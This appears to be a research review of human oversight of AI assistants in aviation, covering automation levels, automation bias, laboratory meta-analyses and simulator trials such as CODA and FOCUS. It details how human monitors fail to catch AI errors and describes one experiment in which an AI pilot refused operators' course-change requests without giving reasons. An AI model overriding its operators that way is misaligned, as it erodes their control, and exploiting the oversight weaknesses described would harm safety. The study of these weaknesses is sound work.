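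Some researchers reject such scales as unscientific and say they treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley reply that levels can change during the work, and that every designer has to choose one anyway. A related objection applies to giving each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues point out that tasks depend on one another. A pilot who no longer does a routine task may lose the information she needs for an emergency.

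### From choosing to being called in

In an invented example, two aircraft at the same altitude will come too close in eight minutes. Once a controller decides on a solution, it takes two minutes for her to give the instruction and for the aircraft to respond.

At level 1B, the assistant shows the conflict and offers two solutions. The controller has up to six minutes to check whether either fits the rest of the traffic, using the ordinary skills of her job. Her main difficulty is noticing what the assistant has left out. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an essay on what AI designers can learn from aviation, describes two forms of "automation bias" in pilots, who either accepted an autopilot's output blindly or failed to act unless it alerted them.

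A system can miss many things even when its accuracy looks high. *Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) cites a camera-based detector of runway debris with an accuracy of about 94 percent. It found 1,566 objects, missed 215 (about one real object in eight) and reported 134 that did not exist. Someone who checked only the places it flagged would have missed those 215 too.

At level 2A, the assistant proposes one solution and sends it once the controller approves. She has to spot anything it has missed, such as a third aircraft that is climbing, and may need to work out her own solution to compare. If other traffic keeps her busy until four minutes remain, she has two minutes to judge the proposal. If the assistant instead sent the instruction unless she vetoed it within 30 seconds, it would have gone out before she looked.

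At level 2B, the assistant has already turned one of the aircraft, and the turn creates a new conflict four minutes away. If the controller sees the turn immediately, she has two minutes to notice the problem, understand that the assistant will not correct it and find another solution. She may well miss the turn, because automation frees people for other tasks, which draw their attention away. The National Academies add that people most easily miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous or outside the centre of their vision. A clearer display of the assistant's reasoning helps people only after they have looked at it.

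At level 3A, the assistant handles the traffic until it reaches its limits, then alerts the controller with three minutes left. She no longer has to discover the problem, but she has one minute to learn which aircraft are involved, what the assistant has told them and what to do next. She needs the full skills of a controller, perhaps after weeks of hardly using them. The alert also comes only if the assistant detects that it is reaching its limits. One of the HAIKU project's test cases is an AI manager for drones and air taxis over cities. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of system "executive" AI.

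### The ironies of automation and of AI

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers of automated systems, such as industrial plants and flight decks, see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator, but leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

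People are badly suited to both remaining jobs. Even highly motivated people find it hard to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Skills fade without practice, yet operators usually have to take over when something is wrong and they need more skill than usual. Operators also find it difficult to check a computer's decisions if the company installed it because it decides faster or better than they do. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. Airlines partly meet this need with simulator sessions in which instructors introduce faults.

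Her argument about monitoring has a limit. Neogi and colleagues note that Fitts's 1951 report on air traffic control described people as poor *passive* monitors, not as poor monitors in general. Designers may therefore be able to improve monitoring by giving people something to do with the information they watch.

Endsley's "Ironies of Artificial Intelligence" (2023) extends Bainbridge's argument. She holds that AI is still not intelligent enough for many of its intended uses. She also argues that as AI becomes more capable and adaptive, people find it harder to understand it, recognise its limits and biases, and learn to compensate for them. A pilot can learn the quirks of a conventional autopilot over the years, but retraining an AI model may remove familiar weaknesses and introduce new ones.

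### Why recovery should get worse

Two ideas link these ironies to the prediction. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues named the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when all is well, but greater dependence on it can make failures worse. Endsley's 2017 "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what they need to know when they have to take over.

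The rate of uncorrected assistant errors is *R* = *f* × *u*, where *f* is the rate at which the assistant makes errors and *u* is the share of those errors that the person fails to correct in time. According to the theory, *u* rises as autonomy increases and as *f* falls.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller working alone leaves 4 uncorrected errors in every 10,000 clearances.

| Arrangement | Assistant's errors per 10,000 | Share the controller misses | Uncorrected assistant errors per 10,000 |
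|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant advises | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Same assistant acts under supervision | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Better assistant acts under supervision | 2 | 75% | 1.5 |

If the same assistant moves from giving advice to acting under supervision, the operation does worse than with no assistant. With the better assistant, the controller recovers from fewer failures than in either other arrangement, but the operation still does better than when she works alone. So poorer recovery alone does not show that more autonomy is a mistake. The formula also leaves out the controller's own errors, which she can still make when choosing among the assistant's suggestions.

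### The case for more autonomy

Because *u* cannot exceed 1, an assistant that makes fewer than 4 errors in 10,000 would outperform this controller even if nobody corrected it. Supporters of autonomy can therefore accept everything Bainbridge wrote about monitoring and conclude that designers should rely less on human monitoring. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* favours keeping humans in charge, but acknowledges that machines can be more accurate than people at some predictions and diagnoses, and that human oversight does not always improve the outcome.

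Delay is an even stronger argument for letting a system act without human approval. A US Air Force system takes control of a fighter aircraft when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. A disoriented or unconscious pilot cannot approve the manoeuvre, and asking would use up the time needed to save him. The National Academies report that the system has been credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent.

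However, developers can measure *f* only in conditions they have thought of. Neogi and colleagues cite a 2013 report for the FAA on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 percent of these incidents, and in more than 45 percent of those cases the pilots had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. Removing pilots would eliminate their errors but also these rescues. But the figures cover only successful interventions, so they cannot show how often pilots make things worse.

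In his work on human-centred AI, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that good designs can provide high levels of both. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the picture and can change the settings. In a cockpit, an assistant might calculate and fly a descent while the pilot sets its limits, previews the path and can change it at any time.

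This is a good model for decisions that allow time for a preview. It is less convincing when time is short, because a controller cannot rerun a conflict the way a photographer can retake a bad picture. A person may also have all the necessary controls but not know that she needs to use them. The National Academies found that intermediate levels of automation improve situation awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

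Another approach is to let the amount of automation change during the work. With *adaptable* automation the person chooses the level, while with *adaptive* automation the system does, for instance when it detects that the person's performance is dropping. People who choose the level themselves can prepare for each change. A 2021 review by Calhoun found that adaptable automation generally did better on workload, performance and user preference, though this was based on a small number of studies. However, people using adaptable automation may be too busy to change the level when they most need to. Miller and colleagues therefore suggested mixing the two.

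### Tool or teammate

Shneiderman also rejects the term "teammate". He wants designers to build powerful tools that people direct and remain responsible for, rather than imitations of a human colleague. Current aviation rules fit this view. American airworthiness standards require equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene. Neogi and colleagues note that such rules rest on the assumption that the aircraft is a tool of its pilots.

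Supporters of the teammate model reply that a tool does only part of a second pilot's job, because a good second pilot also notices what the captain has missed and objects. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* refers to the 1977 Tenerife disaster, in which investigators cited the junior crew's reluctance to challenge the captain as a contributing factor. The essay argues that an AI co-pilot should remain clearly subordinate, but this example suggests that a subordinate also needs to be able to disagree.

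Thinking of the assistant as a teammate also lets designers draw on decades of research into human teams, though Neogi and colleagues warn that not all of the findings will apply to machines. They also argue that a real teammate needs more independence than current systems have. Even so, people may start treating a machine as a colleague once it appears to act independently and adapt to them.

Drogoul and Palanque replace the two labels with seven relationships, sorted by who holds control, authority and responsibility. At one end, the human creates the system or uses it as a tool. In the middle, the human and the system are equal partners, and beyond that the human becomes the system's assistant. They expect that in the coming years aviation will use only relationships in which the human leads.

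If an assistant has the authority to decide but a pilot is responsible for the result, she has to monitor its decisions, a task she would not have without the assistant. She has this extra work whether the assistant is called a teammate or a tool, though calling it a tool can make the work easier to overlook.

### One pilot, or one operator for several aircraft

Electric air taxis are a test of these ideas because their makers plan to fly them with one pilot or none. Advanced automation can give a single pilot more help than she would have in a conventional aircraft, but she loses the second pilot and the cross-checking that airline crews train for. Neogi and colleagues say she needs enough time, situation awareness and skill to intervene. If she lacks any of these, a safety assessment may not be able to count on her to deal with a fault. It is unclear whether a pilot could do anything about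 some faults, such as a catastrophic failure in the system that controls the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft.

An operator who oversees several aircraft must also divide her attention. Too little information may make her inattentive and slow to react, and too much may overload her. A Pennsylvania State University team studied monitoring in a computer simulation of a drone delivery service, in which 5 electric vehicles made 60 flights in a day. One vehicle had a weakened battery and would not have enough energy to finish a flight if nobody noticed the problem.

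None of the monitoring arrangements detected the problem perfectly. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked it. Monitoring also added work, and as workload grew, checks came too late or not at all. The team simulated the work instead of observing people, so boredom cannot explain these results. Even an attentive operator may miss a failure if the information arrives at the wrong time. In real operations, a skipped check is also easy to overlook because it usually has no consequences.

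### What regulators ask of the human role

In Issue 02, EASA divides its human factors guidance into explanations during operation, human-AI teaming, interaction style, error management, and failure management. At Level 1, these topics mainly concern whether the user can understand the output and make a sound decision. At Level 2A, the assistant helps the user reach her own goal. At Level 2B, the two share a goal, so the developer also has to consider how they communicate and share situation awareness.

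The rule proposal NPA 2025-07 responds to the AI Act, whose Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Waller's slides about the proposal, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, also list the risk of de-skilling and the need to adapt training. These requirements match several of Bainbridge's concerns, but a stop button does not give a supervisor the time or skill to use it well. EASA suggests in its 2026 conference paper that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

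*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the monitoring instead of a person. The summary also describes a "net safety benefit" rule, under which an AI that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for a slightly lower assurance level, unless a failure would be catastrophic.

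Delegating oversight to a second system avoids the limits of human vigilance, but only if that system does not miss the same things as the first. It is also a long way off for airliners. EASA's first AI roadmap, in 2020, showed autonomous commercial flights in 2035, based on major companies' plans. By October 2024, EASA did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050.

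## Laboratory experiments on automation, errors and reliance

Theory predicts that more automation improves routine work but makes recovery from failures worse. Laboratory experiments can test this directly because researchers control how much the machine does and when it fails. In a typical experiment, volunteers run a simplified control task with different amounts of help until the automation fails and they have to continue by hand. Most of this research used conventional automation, and experiments with AI that can be convincingly wrong are more recent.

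### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

The main summary of the older work is the 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey. They searched for experiments since 1990 that compared at least two degrees of automation and found 18, in aviation, process control and other fields.

The review ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, which has no natural unit. Manual work got rank 0. A condition ranked higher if the automation did more of the work at one stage, or if it also covered a later stage. For example, a tool that recommends a turn ranks above one that only displays the conflict. The review also ranked the results, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. Two conditions shared a rank for results unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

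For each experiment they then calculated Kendall's *τ*, which shows how consistently one ranking follows another. They compared every pair of conditions and counted the pairs in which the more automated one scored higher (*C*) or lower (*D*). With *N* pairs, of which *T* tied on the result, *τ* = (*C* − *D*)/√[*N*(*N* − *T*)]. Suppose the most automated of three conditions scores higher than the other two, which tie. Then *N* = 3, *C* = 2, *D* = 0 and *T* = 1, so *τ* is about 0.82. *τ* ranges from −1 to 1. It measures the direction of a difference but not its size, so in an experiment with two conditions, any significant difference gives 1 or −1.

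| Outcome | Experiments | Average *τ* as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The gain in routine performance is well supported, since only one of the 16 experiments found the opposite. Performance after a breakdown worsened in five of nine experiments, and situation awareness fell in five of 11 but rose in two. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. That is defensible when theory clearly predicts a direction, but with two-tailed tests only the routine gain would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

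The workload results are also mixed, as six experiments found lower workload with more automation and two found higher. Research on cars is mixed too. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found unsuitable levels of workload under partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

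The loss after a breakdown grew sharply when the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that included this change, *τ* was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues explain this by a known effect in memory research, that people remember better what they have produced themselves, such as their own solution to a conflict.

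In EASA's terms, the boundary lies roughly between levels 1A and 1B, where the assistant starts to suggest courses of action. But if the explanation is right, the greater loss should come at level 2A and above, where the person may no longer make the choice. The figure of −0.90 also has a narrow basis, since only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey co-authored both.

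Onnasch and colleagues found no medium degree of automation that brought the benefits without the risk. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever their ability to take over manually is a serious concern.

In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), participants flew a simulated aircraft, keeping it on track and monitoring other information while engaging targets. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the participant decided whether to release the weapon. Participants responded faster on the monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. So leaving this decision to them did not take attention away from the rest of the work, and may have kept them alert.

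### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested the same predictions on licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different degrees of computer support. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. Workload did not fall as expected, and performance in the failure scenarios did not get worse.

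Jamieson and Skraaning had other reasons for doubt. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they describe an earlier, small experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. They also reanalysed a 2009 experiment in which automation brought a plant from cold start-up to half power. They identified 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop, but concluded from closer analysis that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. Among the older experiments they tabulated, one with airline pilots showed a benefit in routine work, and one with en-route controllers showed no effect on any measure.

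Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They concede that the 2014 meta-analysis lacked experiments with real operators in complex settings, but raise five objections to the nuclear experiment.

- The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, while the computer support went on working.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various readings were, but not what the readings currently showed.
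- The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- With eight crews in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

The objection about the valve is the most relevant to AI assistants. The cockpit equivalent would be an engine fire during which the electronic checklist works normally. A more automated checklist might well help the crew deal with the fire, but to test whether the crew depends on it too much, the experimenters would have to make it skip a step or go blank.

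The objection about the crews' own ratings is weaker because people can misjudge how a tool affects them. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 experiment by the non-profit METR in which software developers with AI tools took 19 percent longer on their tasks but believed they had been 20 percent faster. The crews' ratings justify further investigation but do not show that performance fell.

Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and again warned designers that evidence from complex workplaces is lacking. Elsewhere, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple tasks may not scale up. If they are right, nobody can assume that their nuclear results apply to a control tower either.

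More automation clearly helps with routine laboratory tasks, but novices often do worse when they suddenly lose it. It is still unclear whether trained crews do worse too. Wickens and colleagues call it an open question whether the findings apply to real work settings, even though aviation accident reports often mention the same problems.

### When the AI is there but wrong

In the meta-analysis, a failure meant that the automation broke down completely. Participants had to take over in an unfamiliar situation, but they could tell that the automation had stopped working. A machine-learning assistant can also fail by giving a plausible wrong answer, and then nothing prompts the user to take over.

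Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested this kind of failure in the nursing study described earlier. According to AI Frontiers, participants rated their concern about each intensive-care patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both. The researchers deliberately included cases in which the prediction was good, mediocre or badly wrong.

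Participants did 53 to 67 percent better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages express the shift in concern as a share of the gap between participants' ratings of emergency and other patients when they worked without AI. For example, if they rated emergency patients 8 and the others 4 without AI, the best predictions would move a rating two to three points in the right direction. The most misleading would move it about four to five points in the wrong direction, so that an emergency patient looked no more worrying than a stable one.

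The midpoints of the two ranges are a gain of 60 percent with excellent predictions and a loss of 108 percent with badly misleading ones. If one prediction in ten were badly misleading and the rest were excellent, people would still do about 43 percent better on average with the AI. A hospital that looked only at the average would adopt the tool, even though some of its sickest patients would be worse off.

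The people and the AI had different strengths, so each could in principle have made up for the other's weaknesses. Participants working alone easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong, but a misleading prediction made them misjudge cases they would otherwise have got right. Further analysis suggested that they did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. Morey and colleagues think this happened because the prediction changed how people thought about the patient, not because people were lazy or consciously decided to leave the judgement to the AI.

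The most important point for aviation is that this AI only informed the user. A similar tool for controllers would probably belong to EASA's level 1A. In the meta-analysis, such tools fall on the safer side of the boundary, before the automation starts to select actions. But that result is about people who have to manage without a tool, whereas participants in the nursing study still had one and believed it. A display that marks two converging aircraft as "low risk" could mislead a controller in the same way, even though she makes every decision herself.

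The effect may be a different size for controllers. The nurses judged records of past cases, whereas a controller watches live traffic and may notice the mistake as the aircraft get closer. She may also have a separate conflict alert, but she has less time and other aircraft to watch. AI Frontiers reports that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who recovers from its mistakes, so her licence may offer only limited protection. The study provides little evidence on this because only a dozen of its participants were licensed.

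### Crews with an AI pilot

Two experiments from the Georgia Institute of Technology are closer to aviation. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues) reports one in which an AI pilot flew a simulated tilt-rotor aircraft while a person on board searched for enemy ships. Of the 27 participants analysed, 22 had never flown an aircraft and one had a licence. Each completed eight scenarios, pairing each of four AI behaviours with a low and a high task load.

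In the basic mode, the AI flew a search pattern and immediately went wherever the person told it to. In the second, "collaborative" mode, the person could only request a course change, and the AI sometimes refused without giving a reason. In the third, it steered around the ships' weapon ranges on its own and displayed its planned path. In the last, the person could ask for a better search pattern and then accept or reject the suggestion.

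The unexplained refusals caused the most frustration, and participants said afterwards that this was mainly because they didn't know the AI's reasons. However, the experiment had no version in which the AI refused and gave a reason, so it can't show how much of the frustration came from the lack of an explanation and how much from the refusal itself, which would annoy many people anyway. Frustration also doesn't necessarily mean poor performance. When the task load was low, participants had their best situation awareness with this mode, possibly because they had to keep track of what the AI was doing.

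Under high load, situation awareness was best when people reviewed the AI's suggestions. This fits the idea that making decisions keeps people informed, but the evidence is weak. Agbeyibor and colleagues asked only one question about the situation after each scenario, and the significant difference they report from the basic mode under high load was for the AI that avoided the ships by itself. Relieving people of a demanding task may therefore also leave them more attention for the rest.

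In the second experiment, 60 people played a surveillance game in which they flew one aircraft and an AI flew another. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of preparing them, with 20 people in each group. One group read a six-page description of how the AI made decisions and what it was good and bad at. Another flew a practice round with the AI. The control group learned only how to give it commands.

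The AI's aircraft could withstand more damage, so sending it close to hostile targets to identify their weapons was a sensible strategy. Both prepared groups found this strategy sooner, and the control group moved towards it in later rounds. Average scores hardly differed, at 1,275 points for the control group, 1,287 for the readers and 1,295 for those who had practised. The prepared groups also did somewhat better on a three-question test of what the AI would do next, but the difference was not statistically significant.

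Participants who read the documentation tended to leave all the dangerous work to the AI. This produced safe, middling scores but ruled out the bonus for finishing early, which required taking some risks themselves. Eight of them said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read, and most participants found the AI's formulas too complicated to help during play. Those who had practised were more willing to let the AI act by itself, but reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation, structured practice and free exploration.

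Seven participants controlled the AI so closely that they neglected their own aircraft, and some of them failed a round. An assessor who looked only for people accepting bad proposals would miss this problem, which is the opposite of overreliance.

The main lesson for pilots and controllers is that preparation can change how people use an assistant without changing the average result. The experiment does not show whether preparation would help them catch errors. The AI followed fixed rules, and the researchers did not compare how well the groups dealt with a failure.

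### Do explanations reduce overreliance?

The experiments give limited support to the plausible claim, made in lecture slides from NASA, that transparency supports situation awareness and so can reduce the problems that occur when highly automated systems fail. Onnasch and colleagues found no effect of clearer displays in their 18 experiments, though they warn that they had too little data to rule one out. In the nursing study, annotating the predictions made no significant difference. The annotations highlighted the data behind a patient's condition, much as an assistant might highlight the aircraft behind a predicted conflict, yet participants still followed the wrong predictions.

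The experiment with trajectory suggestions described earlier had more encouraging results, but only for novices who had to work with the figures behind a suggestion. Working with the figures takes time, and a controller with a conflict two minutes away may not have enough.

The effect of showing an assistant's confidence needs a separate test, because the percentage in the nursing study described how likely a patient was to need emergency attention, not how far a nurse should trust that estimate. An experiment could show controllers the same right and wrong proposals with and without a confidence figure. The figure would be useful if it helped them tell right proposals from wrong ones, rather than just making them more willing to reject proposals.

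### Students, frequent errors and short sessions

Participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but only three experiments used experts. Using students could bias the results in either direction. Students lack the skills to take over smoothly, so the results may overstate the loss in performance after a failure. But students haven't spent years with a system that almost never fails, so they may be less complacent than professionals.

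Researchers can test novices first and then repeat the key tests with experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. Aviation researchers could do the same, using students to narrow down the designs and then testing the remaining two or three with controllers, whose time is scarce.

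Realistic error rates are hard to reproduce in an experiment. If an assistant makes one serious error in 1,000 proposals and 20 participants each judge 50 proposals, researchers can expect only one error in the whole experiment. They therefore plant many more, and participants learn to look for them. Researchers can instead give each participant one surprise failure after a long reliable period, which is closer to real work but provides little data. If five of 20 participants miss the failure, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate is about 9 to 49 percent.

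Sessions are also short. Participants in the surveillance game spent 16 minutes on their four scored rounds, too little time for skills to fade or habits of trust to settle.

Results from one kind of human-AI team may not apply to another. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 54 experiments and sorted the teams by features such as who leads and how far members depend on one another. They found so many types that they question whether insights carry over between them. Of the 54 experiments, 34 paired one person with one AI. Games were the most common field of application, and only seven experiments concerned aviation, the military or space. Few of the teams resemble a control tower, where several controllers share the traffic and talk to many crews.

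Within these limits, the laboratory is the best place to study factors that researchers can set exactly: the assistant's reliability and authority, the timing of its output, the type of error and the task load. For example, researchers can present the same wrong descent clearance as a proposal and as an action already under way, and compare how often participants miss it. They can also repeat the same error with and without an explanation. Planting such errors in live traffic would be dangerous, and they occur too rarely for researchers to wait for them.

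## Simulator trials with pilots and controllers

Researchers can use a simulator to plant a dangerous error in an assistant's output and ask working pilots and controllers to deal with it, without putting anyone at risk. The trial is a human-in-the-loop simulation if real users operate the system and can change the outcome. For example, if a controller turns an aircraft too late, it will close in on another one, and she will then have to solve a problem she partly caused. The nurses who judged records of past patients did not have to deal with the results of their decisions.

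### How researchers run a trial

The team starts by writing down what it wants to find out and how it will measure it. Doing this in advance makes it harder to report only the measures that came out well. For example, CODA, a SESAR project that developed an adaptive assistant for en-route controllers, had its *Exploratory Research Plan (ERP)* (2024) ready eight months before its main simulation.

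Participants usually hold a licence for the job they do in the trial, but they still need practice, because a new display slows anyone down at first. If the practice is too short, the trial measures how quickly people learn to use the assistant more than how well they would work with it later.

The trial also needs a baseline, normally the same kind of scenario without the assistant. If everyone does the baseline first, practice can look like a benefit of the assistant. Suppose practice makes pilots five seconds faster in their second run, and the assistant makes them three seconds faster. If all of them use the assistant second, it seems to save eight seconds. If half of them use it first, that half is two seconds slower with it, and averaging the two halves gives the true saving of three seconds.

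Experimenters script the traffic, the weather and any faults. In trials with controllers, staff known as pseudo-pilots answer the radio and enter each instruction into the simulator. In trials with pilots, the crew may know the route in advance but not what will go wrong on it.

Prototypes often lack some functions, which a hidden experimenter can perform instead. This "Wizard of Oz" method lets researchers test an idea before the software exists, but it can't show whether the eventual software will be good enough, because the experimenter may do the job better.

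During the runs, the team collects ratings, physiological signals and simulator logs. Afterwards, it interviews the participants about why they acted as they did, because a log may show that a pilot ignored a warning but not that she took it for a false alarm.

### CODA: predicting when a controller needs help

An adaptive assistant needs some way of telling when to do more. CODA's approach is to predict the controller's mental state and offer help before she is overloaded. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, describes how the system works:

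1. Software forecasts the traffic in the sector and the tasks this will create for the controller.
2. From these tasks, it predicts her workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance. Electrodes on her scalp measure her current state.
3. If a problem is coming, such as a peak in workload, the system selects flights that the AI could handle. An aircraft that will cross the sector without affecting any other traffic is a good candidate.
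4. At the low autonomy setting, CODA proposes these flights and the controller has to approve the handover. At the high setting, the system assigns them to the AI automatically and she can take them back.
5. A yellow circle on the radar screen marks each flight the AI is managing. The controller can also look up her present and predicted state, and the reason why CODA became active.

Suppose the sector has 14 aircraft and is forecast to have 20 in ten minutes. CODA might offer to take four of them. The controller would then handle 16 aircraft but would still have to monitor the other four. At the low setting, she approves only the handover. Once the AI has a flight, her role is close to that of a supervisor at EASA's level 2B.

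The work could also be divided by giving the AI one type of task for all flights, such as accepting aircraft as they enter the sector, or by having it only analyse information when the sector is busy. For technical reasons, the prototype could only be assigned whole flights.

#### The human machine performance envelope

The human performance envelope describes one person's state, while CODA's "human machine performance envelope" is an index of how well the person and the AI work together. The index uses three kinds of data. Physiological signals show the controller's workload, vigilance, fatigue and stress. Questionnaires cover her trust, acceptance, situation awareness and opinion of the explanations. Simulator logs record results such as aircraft trajectories, safety and the number of instructions she gave.

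Combining measures can reveal problems that a single measure would miss. For example, a team may look excellent when judged only by the logs because the controller keeps every aircraft safely apart, even though she is close to exhaustion and distrusts the AI so much that she checks each of its actions.

SESAR Joint Undertaking's *CODA* also describes using the measured states to validate the predicted ones. If the system predicts that a controller is tired but the electrode readings indicate alertness, the prediction or the measurement is wrong.

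Bonelli concludes that the envelope was a strong indicator of how well the controllers and the AI collaborated. That conclusion needs some caution because CODA defines good collaboration by the same three components that make up the index. A more convincing test would compare the index with an independent measure, such as an experienced supervisor's judgement of the same session. A single index can also hide a serious weakness. If low stress offsets poor situation awareness in the total, an assessor could pass a team that is relaxed because it has missed a conflict.

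#### What four controllers did with it

Four controllers tried the complete system in Madrid over five days in March 2025. They worked at realistic positions and spoke to pseudo-pilots. In one scenario, traffic grew steadily. In another, it fell gradually after a busy phase, which let the researchers observe recovery. A third had two sharp peaks with moderate traffic between them.

The controllers' vigilance and situation awareness improved, and their stress and fatigue fell. They found the division of flights logical and their responsibilities relatively clear. The system maintained safety in normal conditions and reduced conflicts at peak times. Efficiency improved slightly, but there was no measurable effect on costs or on the number of aircraft passing through the sector.

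Workload did not change significantly, although preventing overload is CODA's main purpose. Bonelli attributes this to the time needed to learn the system and the need to monitor the AI's aircraft. The second explanation matters more because monitoring continues after users have learned the system. A July 2025 announcement from CODA lists workload among the improvements, but Bonelli's more cautious account seems more reliable.

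Four controllers are also too few to establish whether the system affected the ratings. If it had no effect, all four controllers' ratings would still move in the same direction in one trial out of eight. The repeated runs only give more data on the same four people, who may differ from their colleagues in how readily they accept new tools.

The predictions for workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those for stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time. Weak vigilance predictions are a limitation for an assistant that takes work away from controllers, because it might relieve a busy controller at the right moment but fail to predict that she will then stop paying attention.

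The trial provides little evidence about what happens when the AI mishandles a flight. CODA did not develop the AI that manages the aircraft, and its *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024) assumes that reliable assistants will be available for both routine and complex tasks. It also assumes that employers may monitor controllers' mental states. The project aimed only for technology readiness level 2 and left the effect of connecting CODA to real assistants for later work. The trial's good safety results therefore depend on the assumption that the assistants are reliable, which a later trial has to test.

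CODA builds on several earlier SESAR projects. One of them, MINIMA, used a highly automated system for managing arrivals and addressed the opposite problem, controllers having too little to do. MINIMA's *Evaluation Results* (2018) describes trials in November 2017 that used measurements of brain activity to help decide when to activate tasks for the controller, to keep her involved. A future system may need to take work away from controllers at peaks and return it in quiet periods.

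MAHALO, another predecessor of CODA, studied AI that suggests solutions to air traffic conflicts. CODA planned to use MAHALO's findings to make its assistant adaptable and explainable. CODA studied both when an AI should take over a flight and how it should present its reasoning.

### HAIKU's startle assistant

HAIKU built prototypes for different jobs, including two for the cockpit. Its startle assistant, FOCUS, is a level 1B system for a pilot flying alone, with no colleague to help after a shock. Duchevet, Vo and colleagues describe in *FOCUS* how it is meant to help with stress and situation awareness.

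To reduce stress, a green light in the cockpit brightens and dims in a ten-second cycle, and the pilot breathes in time with it. A wristband vibrates 60 times a minute to imitate a calm heartbeat. To restore situation awareness, the system gives each flight parameter a score that depends on how long ago the pilot looked at it, how important it is and how fast it is changing. When a parameter's score drops below a threshold, a coloured box appears around its display, and a more urgent box follows if the score keeps falling. The box disappears once an eye tracker detects that the pilot has looked at the display.

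Five pilots tested the prototype in an Airbus A320 simulator after about 20 minutes of training. Four were qualified on the A320 and one on a Boeing aircraft. An experimenter stood in for the startle detector, which the team had not yet built. In the first scenario, lightning struck the aircraft on final approach with a bang and a flash, and the automatic systems disconnected. In the second, which only three pilots had time to fly, cargo came loose after take-off and pushed the nose up.

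The lightning startled the pilots, as intended. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their startle at 7.0 and their surprise at 7.6 on average, compared with 3.7 and 5 for the cargo shift. This result is useful in itself, because researchers find it difficult to startle people who know they are in a simulator.

The pilots valued the coloured boxes, rating the help with situation awareness 3.85 out of 5. One pilot noticed a change in speed only when the assistant pointed it out. They were less sure that FOCUS reduced the effects of startle. Some found it hard to concentrate on breathing while they dealt with failed automation, and nobody noticed the vibrating wristband during the flights. The pilots also ignored the display that explained what the assistant was doing, since they had no attention to spare. Training may therefore need to teach users how an emergency assistant works, although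 Duchevet and colleagues warn against building trust in training and then relying on the assistant alone.

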